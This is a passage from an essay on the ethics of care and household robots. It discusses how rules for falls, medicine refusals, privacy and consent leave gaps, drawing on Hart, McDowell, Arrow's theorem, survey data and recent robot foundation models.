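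Ethicists may not agree on what a robot should tell a daughter about her mother's medicines. Some would tell her if the mother's life were in danger, while others would keep the secret as long as the mother was competent. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. They expect consensus in many areas, including eldercare, because people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. That may be true of how often a robot should repeat a reminder, but what the daughter may know is a question about how she and her mother should treat each other, and using a robot doesn't make it easier to answer.

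The reminder robot depends much more on its overseer than the vacuum cleaner does. If the owner is absent, the vacuum cleaner waits beside the ladybird, and the worst result is a dirty floor. In a care home with 60 residents who each take three doses a day, a refusal rate of 5% would lead to nine notifications a day if the reminder robot reported every refusal to a nurse. The nurse would decide each time whether to persuade the resident, wait or ring a doctor, and so would make most of the difficult ethical decisions. If the same robot worked in a private home and nobody answered its call, it could call again, but it would have no rule for what to do after that.

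The dressing robot cannot rely on waiting as a safe response. If the user says "stop" with one arm in a sleeve while her carer is out, the robot must either keep handling her against her wishes or leave her half dressed until someone comes back.

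## Why do open-ended household roles raise cases that rules do not settle?

ALMI's repaired fall rule leaves a gap even when nothing unusual happens. If the user falls, is responsive and refuses help, the robot must not call emergency support for one minute. After that minute, the rule neither requires a call nor forbids one. A robot would comply if it called after 61 seconds, or if it went back to fetching pasta and never called. Whether it calls depends on the rest of its software, which its designers may have written with cooking in mind.

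If the designers try to fill the gap by deciding what the robot should do in the second minute, the answer will depend on who is refusing.

| The user who refuses | Why her case differs | What the robot would have to detect | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucid woman who slipped on a rug | The decision is hers | Whether she understands her situation | None, unless she is still on the floor much later |
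| A woman with concussion | She may sound well and then get worse | Whether she hit her head or is confused | Call despite the refusal |
| A drunk woman | She may be able to decide properly in a few hours | Whether she is drunk, and how she is breathing | Stay, ask again, and call if her breathing changes |
| A woman living with dementia | The question may frighten her, or she may always have hated hospitals | Whether she can make this decision, and what she wanted earlier | Ring a relative she chose in advance |

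Each row needs at least one measure that the repaired rule lacks, and some of the measures are hard to tell apart. Slurred speech can come from drink, a stroke or a lifelong speech impairment. More than one row can also apply at once. If a drunk woman has hit her head, one exception requires the robot to wait beside her and another requires it to call. The dementia row is plausible, since ALMI's intended user has a mild cognitive impairment. Automated checks would catch these cases only if someone had already listed them as concerns.

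On a hospital ward, the designers could avoid most of the entries in the table by having a nurse attend every fall. They do not have that option when the robot has an open-ended household role. The robot that detects the fall may also have poured the wine, kept the list of medicines and let in a visitor, and any of these may affect what it should do next.

### A default fixes the action

Designers can handle every case that no rule covers with a single default, such as "otherwise, stop and ask". In the SLEEC language, "otherwise" applies only to missed deadlines, so designers have to build a general default as a separate part of the software.

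The rules specify what the robot does in some of the situations it can tell apart, and the default specifies what it does in all the others. The specification is therefore complete, as it would be for a robot that always stands still. To show that the specification is also right, somebody would have to show that the robot's action is acceptable in every one of those situations, and having a default does not help to show that.

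A robot can do harm by stopping, for example when a user has one arm in a sleeve. Nor can it safely freeze while it waits for an answer if it is steadying a man on the stairs or holding a pan of hot oil over a flame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes a similar point about drivers in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Drivers sacrifice little by stopping to look and listen, unless they are taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes self-driving cars that stop at the side of the road when a situation is ambiguous, but adds that a car with no backup driver may be unable to reach a completely safe state. Asking the user doesn't always settle the matter either. The woman on the floor has already answered, and the designers still have to decide what to make of her answer.

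A panel could instead try to judge each situation in advance. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations. If the panel spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year, it would need almost nine years, and every further fact would double the time.

Nobody writes a separate rule for each situation, because rules are practical only when one can cover many. The exception for refusals in the repaired fall rule depends on two facts, whether the user is responsive and whether she assents. If the robot can detect 18 other yes-or-no facts, the exception treats 2¹⁸ = 262,144 situations alike. Anyone who says the rule is right therefore also claims that, unless another rule applies, none of those 18 facts should change the response in any of these situations.

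### Open texture

Hart thinks two handicaps prevent us from writing rules that settle every case in advance without requiring a further choice. We don't know what facts will arise, and because we haven't foreseen them, we haven't fully decided what we want. He thinks we could write such rules if the world had a finite number of features, and we knew them all and every way they could combine.

Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who made it were thinking of cars and buses, and they decided that quiet mattered more than the convenience of driving through. They had not decided whether quiet mattered more than the pleasure of children in toy electric cars, because the question had never come up. When it does, somebody has to choose between those two interests. Similarly, the designers of a fall rule may have decided that a lucid woman's wishes outweigh a bruised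 hip. They may never have considered whether her wishes outweigh a one-in-fifty chance of bleeding in the brain, and better sensors would not settle that question.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, describes general words as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates are debatable, and someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether a rule about vehicles covers them. He later called this feature of rules their open texture. The curtain rule, also the example in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, depends on two such terms, "undressed" and "highly distressed". A woman in the bath is undressed, but it is less clear whether the word covers a woman in a nightdress, or in a hospital gown open at the back.

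A robot's software classifies a person in a nightdress as "dressed" or "undressed" using a threshold that a designer chose or training pictures that somebody labelled. The software represents the world as a finite list of features, as in Hart's imaginary case. Hart calls this kind of approach freezing the meaning of a rule, and objects that it settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A robot can therefore still act when a rule has open texture, but its action may depend on a decision that nobody knew they were making.

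Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that a rule's wording may not settle even its core cases. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but we can't tell whether the rule should keep it out without knowing the rule's purpose. A fall detector that relies on posture could produce a similar case. A woman lies on a mat doing breathing exercises with her headphones on. Because she is on the floor and doesn't respond, the repaired rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes. An exception for exercise would prevent the false alarm, but it would also apply to a woman who collapses while exercising.

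Hart thinks rules work well where one fact nearly always outweighs the others, as with killing, for which we recognise only a few fairly simple exceptions. ALMI's smoke-alarm rule is of this kind, with burnt toast as the main exception. Rules about refusals and secrets are less promising, because people's views of a refusal or a secret depend on so many circumstances. A household robot can therefore have reliable rules for some emergencies and still receive requests every day that its rules handle badly.

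### Telling which facts matter

If the robot can't treat every fact as important, it needs a way to pick out the important ones. Philosophers discuss this as a version of the frame problem, which was originally a technical difficulty in logic. If painting a box changes its colour, a program also needs a statement that painting doesn't move it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that M actions and N properties require almost M × N statements of this kind, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000. Researchers have more or less solved this technical problem with formal defaults, under which a fact stays the same unless there is evidence that something changed it.

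The broader problem is deciding which facts are relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if its job is to make tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. The robot could use a list of relevant facts for each context, but to recognise the context it would already need to know which facts were relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as the start of an infinite regress.

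The woman who refuses help after a fall might be taking a blood thinner, which makes a knock on the head more dangerous. If the robot also reminds her to take her tablets, the name of the drug is already in its database. Software could easily retrieve it, but the fall rule doesn't refer to it. A person or program has to recognise that the medicine list is relevant here and that the shopping list isn't, unless it suggests heavy drinking.

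The frame problem doesn't prove that a household robot must fail. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the broader philosophical objections as only superficially related to the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also overlook consequences they had the information to foresee, and that an engineer who only wants more useful programs can ignore much of the debate. The classic objections are aimed at machines that reason over stored sentences, and not all robots do.

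The *Encyclopedia* reports the critics' argument that classical AI succeeded in narrow domains, such as chess, where the set of potentially relevant facts is fixed and known beforehand. This helps explain why defined tasks are easier. A designer can choose the relevant facts by hand for a robot that reminds one patient about one tablet, but nobody can finish choosing them for a general helper before the residents start asking for things.

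### Can anyone write moral knowledge down?

If McDowell (1979) is right in *Virtue and Reason*, designers could not fully capture excellent moral judgement by asking someone who has it to write down what she knows. He argues that a kind and sensible person can see what a situation requires without deriving the answer from principles. However carefully she wrote her outlook down as rules, she would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she hadn't changed her mind. McDowell thinks some cases are hard because the right answer doesn't come from applying a rule. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a handout for an ethics course, calls the view he opposes a "deductive paradigm", on which hard cases only look hard because we haven't been clever enough to work out how our principles apply.

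Jonathan Dancy, a defender of moral particularism, argues that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from a library. In a home, a woman's enjoyment of a phone call is normally a reason not to interrupt her. But if the caller is a fraudster who has been charming her for weeks, her enjoyment may be part of what is wrong. If so, a robot that always scores enjoyment as a reason not to interrupt would misjudge the case.

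A defender of general duties can reply that her enjoyment still counts in favour of the call but the fraud outweighs it. The two accounts often recommend the same action, so a designer doesn't always have to choose between them, but the choice matters more for how the software combines reasons. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explores McDowell's idea that a moral requirement "silences" other considerations. A defeater comes closer to silencing than a weighted sum, in which every consideration keeps its weight, because a defeater can cancel the normal response however strong the reasons for it were.

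Even a complete table of actions would depend on the sensible person's judgement. A robot with twenty yes-or-no measures can distinguish only 1,048,576 situations, so she could choose an action for each and the robot would match her verdicts exactly. But she would need judgement to fill in every row, and nobody could tell from the finished table how to extend it if the robot acquired a twenty-first measure. Two homes could also produce the same readings and need different actions, because the facts that distinguish them aren't among the twenty.

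McDowell and Dancy give good reasons to doubt that rules can replace judgement entirely, but they don't show how often a particular robot would go wrong. A robot whose rules failed in one case in 10,000 might do better than a tired carer, but only trials could show whether it did.

### When assent stops standing for autonomy

The repaired fall rule uses assent as a proxy for autonomy. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A woman may say yes because her daughter is standing over her, because the robot has already asked four times, or because she misheard the question. The robot records assent in each case, but she hasn't really made the decision herself.

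A refusal of help can dangerously mislead the robot. Suppose a woman is on the floor because her partner pushed her. He is standing beside her when the robot asks whether to call for help, and she says she is fine. The robot correctly detects that she is responsive and has refused, so it does not call, as the rule requires. It ends up protecting the partner instead of the woman, even though its sensors work, its rules are consistent and its software follows them.

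The designers could add a measure called underPressure, but the robot would need another proxy to detect pressure. If it used the presence of another person, it would treat a helpful neighbour as a source of pressure and miss a threat that the partner made the day before. The robot could wait until she was alone and ask again, as doctors sometimes do with patients, but an injured person may not be able to wait.

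A proxy can also become unreliable because someone has a reason to produce the signal. For example, a manufacturer might judge its robots by how often users accept help. Users will probably accept help more often from a robot that asks "Shall I just make sure you're all right?" than from one that asks "Do you want me to call an ambulance?", but fewer of them will know what they have agreed to.

An open-ended role adds to the difficulty because the robot has to interpret assent to many different things. In a rule about falls, "yes" answers one question that the designers chose. But if a resident says yes when the robot offers to tidy the hall, it is unclear whether he has agreed to let it throw away the letters on the table. The designers could make the robot ask about every object, but a resident who hears forty questions will soon start saying yes to all of them.

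### The gap between intention and specification

Burton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from engineering, without relying on a theory of moral knowledge. They describe a semantic gap between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. They say this gap arises because the system's surroundings are complex and keep changing, the system itself is complex and may change as it learns, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement.

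One of their examples is a driver who crosses a solid line to get round an obstacle. This breaks a traffic rule, but other drivers may expect it, and a self-driving car that kept strictly to the rule could be hit from behind. Another is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states and ignores the patient's history. Because it uses only the electronic record, it might recommend more fluid for a patient when any clinician at the bedside could tell that the patient already had too much. The fall rule is much cruder. Its two measures give only four states, and it treats a third fall in one day the same as the first.

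Burton and colleagues list several ways to narrow the gap, all of which restrict what the system does. Engineers can confine a car to certain roads and weather, limit what its learned components may decide, or keep a human in charge. For a household robot, the equivalent would be to list its rooms, jobs and permitted requests and have someone supervise it, so it would no longer be a general helper.

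Burton and colleagues argue that teaching a robot by example instead of by rules shifts the problem from specifying the intended behaviour to showing that the robot has learned it. Their case studies mainly concern physical harm, and the gap between intended and learned behaviour is probably wider for privacy or dignity. They describe how this gap arises but don't measure it, and it could be small for some household jobs.

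### What the mathematical results rule out

Some writers make the stronger claim that computability theory limits moral machines in principle. They often rely on Rice's theorem, which *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) states as a limit on verification. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) gives "harm humans" as an example of such a property. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) starts from Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. It argues that a machine can't know in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever.

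These theorems apply to arbitrary programs running on machines with unlimited memory. A robot's controller has fixed memory and therefore a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search can in principle determine whether it will ever break a given rule. The Care-O-bot researchers searched models with millions of states in this way. Engineers can also choose to write a program that they are able to check. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* acknowledges that restricted versions of the problem gave rise to formal verification, but considers those techniques unusable for a superintelligent machine that takes the whole state of the world as its input.

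Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use the same theorem to argue for designing safety in from the start. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard, but argue that engineers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. They also want a guarantee that the system finishes in a finite number of steps. A household robot could meet a similar requirement with a timer that makes it take a default action if it hasn't decided within half a second. The timer would prevent endless searching, though the default may still be the wrong action.

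Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the general claim that deciding whether a machine is moral is necessarily impossible. He finds that Rice's theorem can't always settle whether it is possible to decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait. The problem is simpler for SLEEC rules because the logical translation by Troquard and colleagues uses a finite number of yes-or-no variables. A program can therefore always work out which duties follow, at worst by trying every combination.

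The time this takes is a more practical concern. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, distinguishes problems that no algorithm can solve from problems that take too long to solve. His example is choosing the best salad from a bar where some ingredients clash, so one has to compare every combination. At a billion combinations a second, 30 ingredients take about a second, 50 take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is correct for one combination a second.) The time needed to solve many ethical problems grows in the same way, for example when a machine has to find the plan with the best consequences for everyone. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that machines will have to accept solutions that are good enough.

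This matters for a robot that tries to find the best possible plan for a whole household, but hardly for one that applies a few dozen short rules. People can't compare every combination either, so the result doesn't show that a human carer would do better. None of the theorems explains the problem in the concussed woman's case, which the controller settles almost instantly.

### How law and engineering live with incomplete rules

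Legal systems have worked with open-textured rules for centuries, and Hart describes several ways they cope. A legislature can set a broad standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave an expert body to write detailed rules for each industry. It can also require reasonable care and let the courts decide afterwards whether someone took it. Later courts may treat these decisions as precedents, so each case makes the standard more definite.

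This depends on arrangements that most homes lack: somebody to bring the case, and an adjudicator to hear both sides and give a decision that others can use. The woman on the floor needs an answer within minutes, and if the robot gets it wrong, she may never complain. The standard of reasonable care also depends on people being able to make sensible judgements before a court reviews them. Sharkey reports the philosopher James Moor's view that a lack of common sense and knowledge of the world is a major barrier for machines meant to reason about ethics.

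A manufacturer or care provider could set up a panel as a substitute. The panel could review difficult cases from many homes, publish its decisions and have engineers update the rules, much like Hart's expert body. It would need enough information about private homes to understand what had happened, and residents would have to accept its authority.

Engineers reply that no specification is ever complete. Burton and colleagues agree that capturing people's intentions is already a general problem for complex systems. Engineers deal with it by analysing and reviewing requirements and by running statistically representative field tests. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that autonomy doesn't overturn existing safety processes, although engineers have to add new methods to them. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance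 for AI-based autonomy*, say more cautiously that extended methods "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

The specification of an ordinary product can leave decisions to the user. A kettle's, for example, doesn't say whom to make tea for. When a robot acts alone, nobody is there to make the decisions that its specification leaves out. Representative testing is also harder for household robots. A tester can sample hospital corridors and expect the next one to be similar, but a sample of household requests may go out of date as soon as residents discover what else the robot can do.

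Experience offers the best hope of improvement, because designers can add exceptions as cases come to light. Suppose some dangerous kind of refusal occurs once in 10,000 days of use. One household would see it about once in 27 years, but a manufacturer with 10,000 robots in use would see it about once a day, so designers could learn about cases that are rare in any one home.

They would still need to know that the cases had happened. The robot records "user refused, no call made" whether it accepted the refusal rightly or wrongly. Somebody would have to connect the log with a hospital admission the next day, and the user may have good reasons to keep her medical records from the manufacturer.

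Designers can also estimate how often a robot will receive a kind of request they have not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a manufacturer sorts 10,000 household requests into kinds and finds that 600 kinds occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 600/10,000, or 6%. A household that makes 50 requests a day would then make about three requests of a new kind daily. For a robot that only gives medicine reminders, the chance might be close to zero.

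A manufacturer could use this estimate to measure how open-ended a role is and whether the role becomes more predictable over time. But the result depends on how people sort the requests. If they put "throw those letters away" in the same category as "throw that box away", the request about the letters will not appear new, even if the letters belong to somebody else.

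## Whose values should the rules follow when people disagree?

If a resident tells the robot to throw away somebody else's letters, a designer who has foreseen the request still has to decide whose wishes count. Better sensors and longer rules don't remove this problem. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has refused her heart tablet and understands that the harm becomes severe after eight hours. The robot has all this information, and so does her daughter. The mother wants to keep the refusal private, but the daughter wants the robot to send a message. Designers can add a missing exception once somebody notices the fact it should depend on. Here nobody has missed a fact, and any exception would favour one woman over the other.

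In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) applies to care robots the philosopher John Rawls's list of reasons why careful, rational people still reach different moral conclusions. Some of the reasons concern conflicting evidence or vague words, and research or clearer definitions might help with these. But people can also agree about what matters and weigh it differently, because their weighing depends on their whole life experience. For example, a mother and daughter may disagree about a robot without either making a mistake that a designer could point out. The daughter may put safety first because she once found her father dead in the kitchen, while her mother may put privacy first because she has watched friends gradually lose their independence.

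### Who has a claim on the robot?

The person who buys a household robot may not live with it. A son who pays for his mother's robot may feel entitled to reports about her medicine because he paid for it. She may reply that he also paid for her stairlift, and that gave him no right to know when she goes to bed.

A guest has a different kind of claim. The resident wants the camera on in case she falls, but a friend who comes for coffee and talks about her divorce in front of it has not agreed to be recorded and may not know that she is. Authority can also depend on the subject. A nine-year-old may ask the robot for biscuits that his mother has forbidden, but the biscuits and the robot belong to his grandmother, who always lets him have them.

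A robot can rank the people who give it orders. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, describe a version of Care-O-bot that can tell its user from visitors and gives her orders more authority than theirs. If her visiting grandson asked for biscuits, the robot would bring them as soon as she agreed. This settles whose orders the robot follows, but her authority over her own robot doesn't obviously extend to what somebody else's child eats.

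### Can people agree on rules?

Developers could ask people what they would accept. To test whether this produces usable rules, researchers ran an online survey about Annie, a patient who refuses her medicine. Of the 304 people who completed it, the researchers kept 223, excluding those who failed a control question or had a duplicate or apparently non-US IP address.

Respondents considered twelve things a robot might do. Six concerned Annie's privacy and ranged from taking no action, through texting a person she trusts, to texting people on a list she couldn't change. The other six concerned her autonomy. They ranged from accepting her decision or asking again, through switching off her television or blocking the doorway, to restraining her and giving the medicine by force. The researchers also varied the condition Annie would develop without the medicine, from mild vision impairment to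 acute schizophrenia. For each of eight conditions, respondents marked every action they would permit.

Respondents agreed only moderately. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of them gave the same answer. They accepted more actions as the condition became more severe, especially where only privacy was at stake. In a straight-line fit to the answers, the share of privacy-related actions that people would permit rises from about 45% for the mildest condition to 67% for the most severe, while the share for autonomy rises from 32% to 43%.

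Respondents also ranked the actions by how much they violated privacy or autonomy. Agreement on these rankings was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers adjusted for differences in ranking, people agreed no better about what the robot may do. Apparently, two people can find a message to the doctor equally intrusive and still disagree about whether Annie's illness justifies it.

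The researchers nevertheless derived five rules from the answers:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain anyone.
- It should always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
- If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
- It should never restrict a patient whose condition is less severe.

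Respondents said only what they would permit, and being allowed to repeat a request doesn't mean having to repeat it every time. The rules also leave out the cases where designers most need help because people disagreed, namely whether to tell anyone when the condition was mild and how far to restrict a patient when it was severe.

A 75% threshold can leave one person in four opposed to a rule, and Annie might be that person. The respondents had a median age of 34 and few worked in health care, so their answers are weak evidence of what older patients, relatives and nurses would accept. The researchers suspect that people disagreed partly because they imagined different robots, and expect more agreement about a real robot in a known setting. A fuller description of the robot would probably reduce disagreement, but some people would still value privacy more than others.

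Draper, Sorell and colleagues held 21 focus groups in the UK, France and the Netherlands for *Ethical dimensions of human-robot interactions in the care of older people*. Older people and their carers differed over how well older users would receive the technology. When older people and carers have discussed values, they have tended to agree that autonomy often comes first, but that safety does in certain cases. People who agree on this can still disagree about which cases are exceptions. An older person refusing a heart tablet is an obvious candidate.

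### A vote that gives no answer

A household could vote on the matter. Suppose the resident, her daughter and a visiting nurse each rank three responses to the refused tablet, with 1 as the best.

| Voter | Say nothing | Remind again | Tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Daughter | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nurse | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The resident wants to be left alone. The daughter wants to know, but thinks more reminders will only make her mother stubborn. The nurse favours another reminder and thinks silence is the worst choice.

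The resident and the daughter prefer "say nothing" to "remind again". The resident and the nurse prefer "remind again" to "tell the daughter". The daughter and the nurse prefer "tell the daughter" to "say nothing". Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no ranking.

The robot's software could still produce a winner by comparing two options and then comparing the better one with the third. But in this household, the option left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever programs the order of the comparisons decides whether the daughter gets a message.

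Other ways of combining rankings have problems too, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. Arrow's theorem applies when there are at least two voters and three options. It shows that no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
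- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Under the theorem, this family can still agree, and some votes can still succeed. Only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of three people's rankings produce a cycle like this one, a chance of one in 18 if all combinations are equally likely. The daughter could end the cycle by deciding that another reminder is better than silence. "Remind again" would then beat each alternative by two votes to one.

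Arrow's theorem also deals only with rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. The family could score the options instead, but somebody would have to decide whether the daughter's fear counts for as much as her mother's irritation. The theorem doesn't determine who should have a vote either. Arrow's term for a person whose preferences always prevail is a dictator. That would be alarming in a government, but it is normal for an adult to have the final say about her own medicine.

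### Letting the resident decide

Sorell and Draper defend this kind of authority, giving the older person's autonomy priority over other values, including safety and social contact. Their framework is for frail older people, especially those living alone, who have the capacity to make their own decisions. A middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry may still choose a partner she dislikes. Sorell and Draper argue that we would need a reason to treat an older person differently. Being forgetful or unsteady isn't enough, because we don't take decisions away from younger people with the same problems.

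On this view, the robot should not tell the daughter. Sorell and Draper prefer sensors that alert the user to a missed dose and let her decide whether to take it. They would even let the user decide whether a fall counts as an emergency. They acknowledge that technology centred on the user may add to her family's worries.

They do make an exception for a user who tells a lifting robot to drop her from a balcony. The robot should refuse because it normally can't tell whether the request is competent and autonomous. But a robot normally can't tell whether a woman's refusal of her heart tablet is competent and autonomous either. A defender could reply that the fall would be immediate, irreversible and caused by the robot, whereas a missed tablet leaves several hours for somebody to talk to her. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the priority of autonomy depend on how bad the harm is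 and how soon it comes, which is what the mother and daughter disagree about.

Sorell and Draper's argument doesn't cover the guest. They distinguish monitoring in the home from state surveillance partly because home monitoring is for the benefit of the person monitored, who has consented to it. The friend who talks about her divorce hasn't consented, and the monitoring isn't for her benefit. Giving priority to the user's autonomy also doesn't settle disagreements between couples. If a wife wants the bedroom camera on because her husband falls at night, and he wants it off, somebody first has to decide which of them is the user.

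Even with a single user, the robot has to predict what she would want in situations she hasn't discussed. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) proposes a system that would learn this. Designers would first interview people who need care, to find out which values matter to them. During a training phase, the system would ask its user what to do when these values conflict, for example whether to send her medical readings to a hospital. It would estimate from her answers how she ranks health, privacy and autonomy, and adjust the estimate based on her judgements of its later decisions. A user who cared a lot about autonomy and worried little about accidents would get less obtrusive interventions.

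In her later paper, Misselhorn calls such a system a moral avatar, meaning a representation or extension of the user's moral character. She thinks it might protect autonomy better than relatives or carers, who may be tempted to impose their own views. As a safeguard, the user must be able to override it at any time. But Misselhorn also says that the avatar decides when the user can't. A woman can dismiss a reminder to take her tablet, but she can't override anything if she is unconscious on the floor, which is when a wrong guess could do the most harm.

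The system might also learn preferences that reflect a user's low self-worth rather than her values. Misselhorn warns that some older people don't believe they deserve care, because they feel useless to society. She recommends discussing such views in interviews and focus groups instead of just recording them. Without that discussion, a system might learn only that its user never wants to trouble her daughter.

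Misselhorn deliberately leaves out relatives and carers because she thinks people who can still make decisions should determine which values govern their own care. She would not use the same approach for self-driving cars, because they affect many people besides their owners. A robot that films a guest also affects someone besides the resident. The avatar can represent the resident's opinion of the recording, but it has learned nothing about the guest's.

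Misselhorn's proposal and Sorell and Draper's are both for users without cognitive impairment, so neither is designed for someone who develops dementia. Suppose a woman spends two years teaching her avatar that she values privacy above health. Later, confused and frightened, she keeps asking for her daughter. If the system keeps learning, it may treat a symptom as a change of values. If the designers freeze the old ranking, the robot may keep the daughter away because of preferences her mother no longer has. Confusion caused by an infection can clear up within days, so the designers would also need a way to unfreeze the ranking.

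### Setting the priorities in advance

Other people could decide which values take priority before anyone uses the robot. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, explain how a team might do this for cases where someone refuses medicine. The robot follows the rules the team writes and, despite the paper's title, doesn't negotiate with the user.

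The method uses a decision ladder, a diagram that divides a decision into steps. On the way up, the robot responds to a timer, registers the refusal and checks whether the medicine is critical. At the top, people decide whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy comes first. On the way down, the robot turns their choice into tasks. In the worked example, the robot must give a critical, urgent medicine and call support within one minute. If the urgency is low, it has two hours. The written rule also allows two hours for moderate urgency, but the coded version doesn't. If the medicine isn't critical, the robot calls support after the tenth refusal.

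The ladder makes clear who decides what, but under it, refusing a critical medicine only gains the resident some time. The rules include no check of whether she understands the risk. MedEthEx, by contrast, would accept a fully autonomous refusal of a life-saving drug, and most respondents in the survey about Annie rejected the use of force. Townsend and colleagues don't explain how a robot should give medicine to someone who has refused it.

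Townsend and colleagues don't claim that the resulting choices are right. They ask the people who write the rules to use Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing as if they didn't know which person in the situation they would be. This could protect the guest, since everyone on the panel would have to choose as if they might be her. It helps less with the tablet, because people may disagree about whether it is worse for a woman to die without a drug or to receive it against her will.

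Who is on the panel also matters. Townsend and colleagues include patients at one point but later name only medical professionals and carers. Their case is hypothetical, and they leave collecting people's views to future work.

A legislature or care provider could go further and impose one ranking of values on every home, such as safety first, then autonomy, then privacy. A uniform legal rule could do more for guests than any other proposal here. If the law banned recording without consent, the friend would be protected whatever the resident preferred, and she could know that before visiting.

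A strict order would be crude in the resident's case. If safety always came first, the smallest reduction in risk would justify any restriction, and the robot could never bring her hot tea. Townsend and colleagues similarly warn that a harm may be minor compared with a grave infringement of autonomy. The order would therefore need thresholds, and people who disagree about the order will probably disagree about the thresholds too. A care provider might also choose thresholds that protect it from complaints, such as one that makes the robot report every refusal.

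Calinescu and colleagues list how to negotiate an agreed ranking of values as an open problem in their field. They accept that disagreement between stakeholders may lead a team to cancel a robot. Cancellation protects the guest completely, but it gives every objector a veto over a robot that the resident may badly want.

A legislature or provider could at least specify what happens when a user's capacity to make decisions changes. A single switch from putting autonomy first to putting safety first would be too simple, because a person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an assessment therefore concerns a particular decision at a particular time. A woman may be able to turn away a visitor in the morning but unable to weigh up the risks of a heart drug that evening. The Act also requires people to assume that an adult has capacity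 unless somebody establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks it.

Somebody also has to tell the robot that the mother's capacity has changed. If the provider's app lets the daughter do this, she can win the argument about the tablet by recording that her mother can no longer decide.

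## Can a learned model judge the cases that rules leave open?

Somebody has to write down a panel's ranking of values, or enter a daughter's assessment of her mother's capacity in an app, before the robot can use it. Makers of general-purpose robots mostly train a model on images, language and recorded movements instead. The model then produces behaviour for requests that nobody listed, such as "throw those letters away".

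### From a spoken request to a movement

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the system that Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. It divides the work between a reasoning model and an action model:

1. The reasoning model receives the user's words together with video from the robot's cameras.
2. It breaks the request into steps, such as finding the letters, picking them up and carrying them to the bin.
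3. It passes each step to the action model, which turns images and words into motor commands.
4. It watches the video to tell whether the step has worked, retries if necessary, and moves on.

In one demonstration, somebody asks a humanoid called Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can and puts it in the bin. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can also give the reasoning model other tools, such as web search, and that the model chooses when to call them.

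This system doesn't need a written list of tasks. However, while an engineer can work out from ALMI's three rules when the robot must call for help, nobody can work out from millions of training examples what a robot will do with a particular pile of letters. The system may also accept requests it can't carry out. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for the version that runs on the robot itself lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training.

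### What home robots can do unaided

NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X, went on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. On 30 April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production. The robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, and 1X planned to make the first customer deliveries later in the year. DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO's control model learned from recordings of people operating robots remotely.

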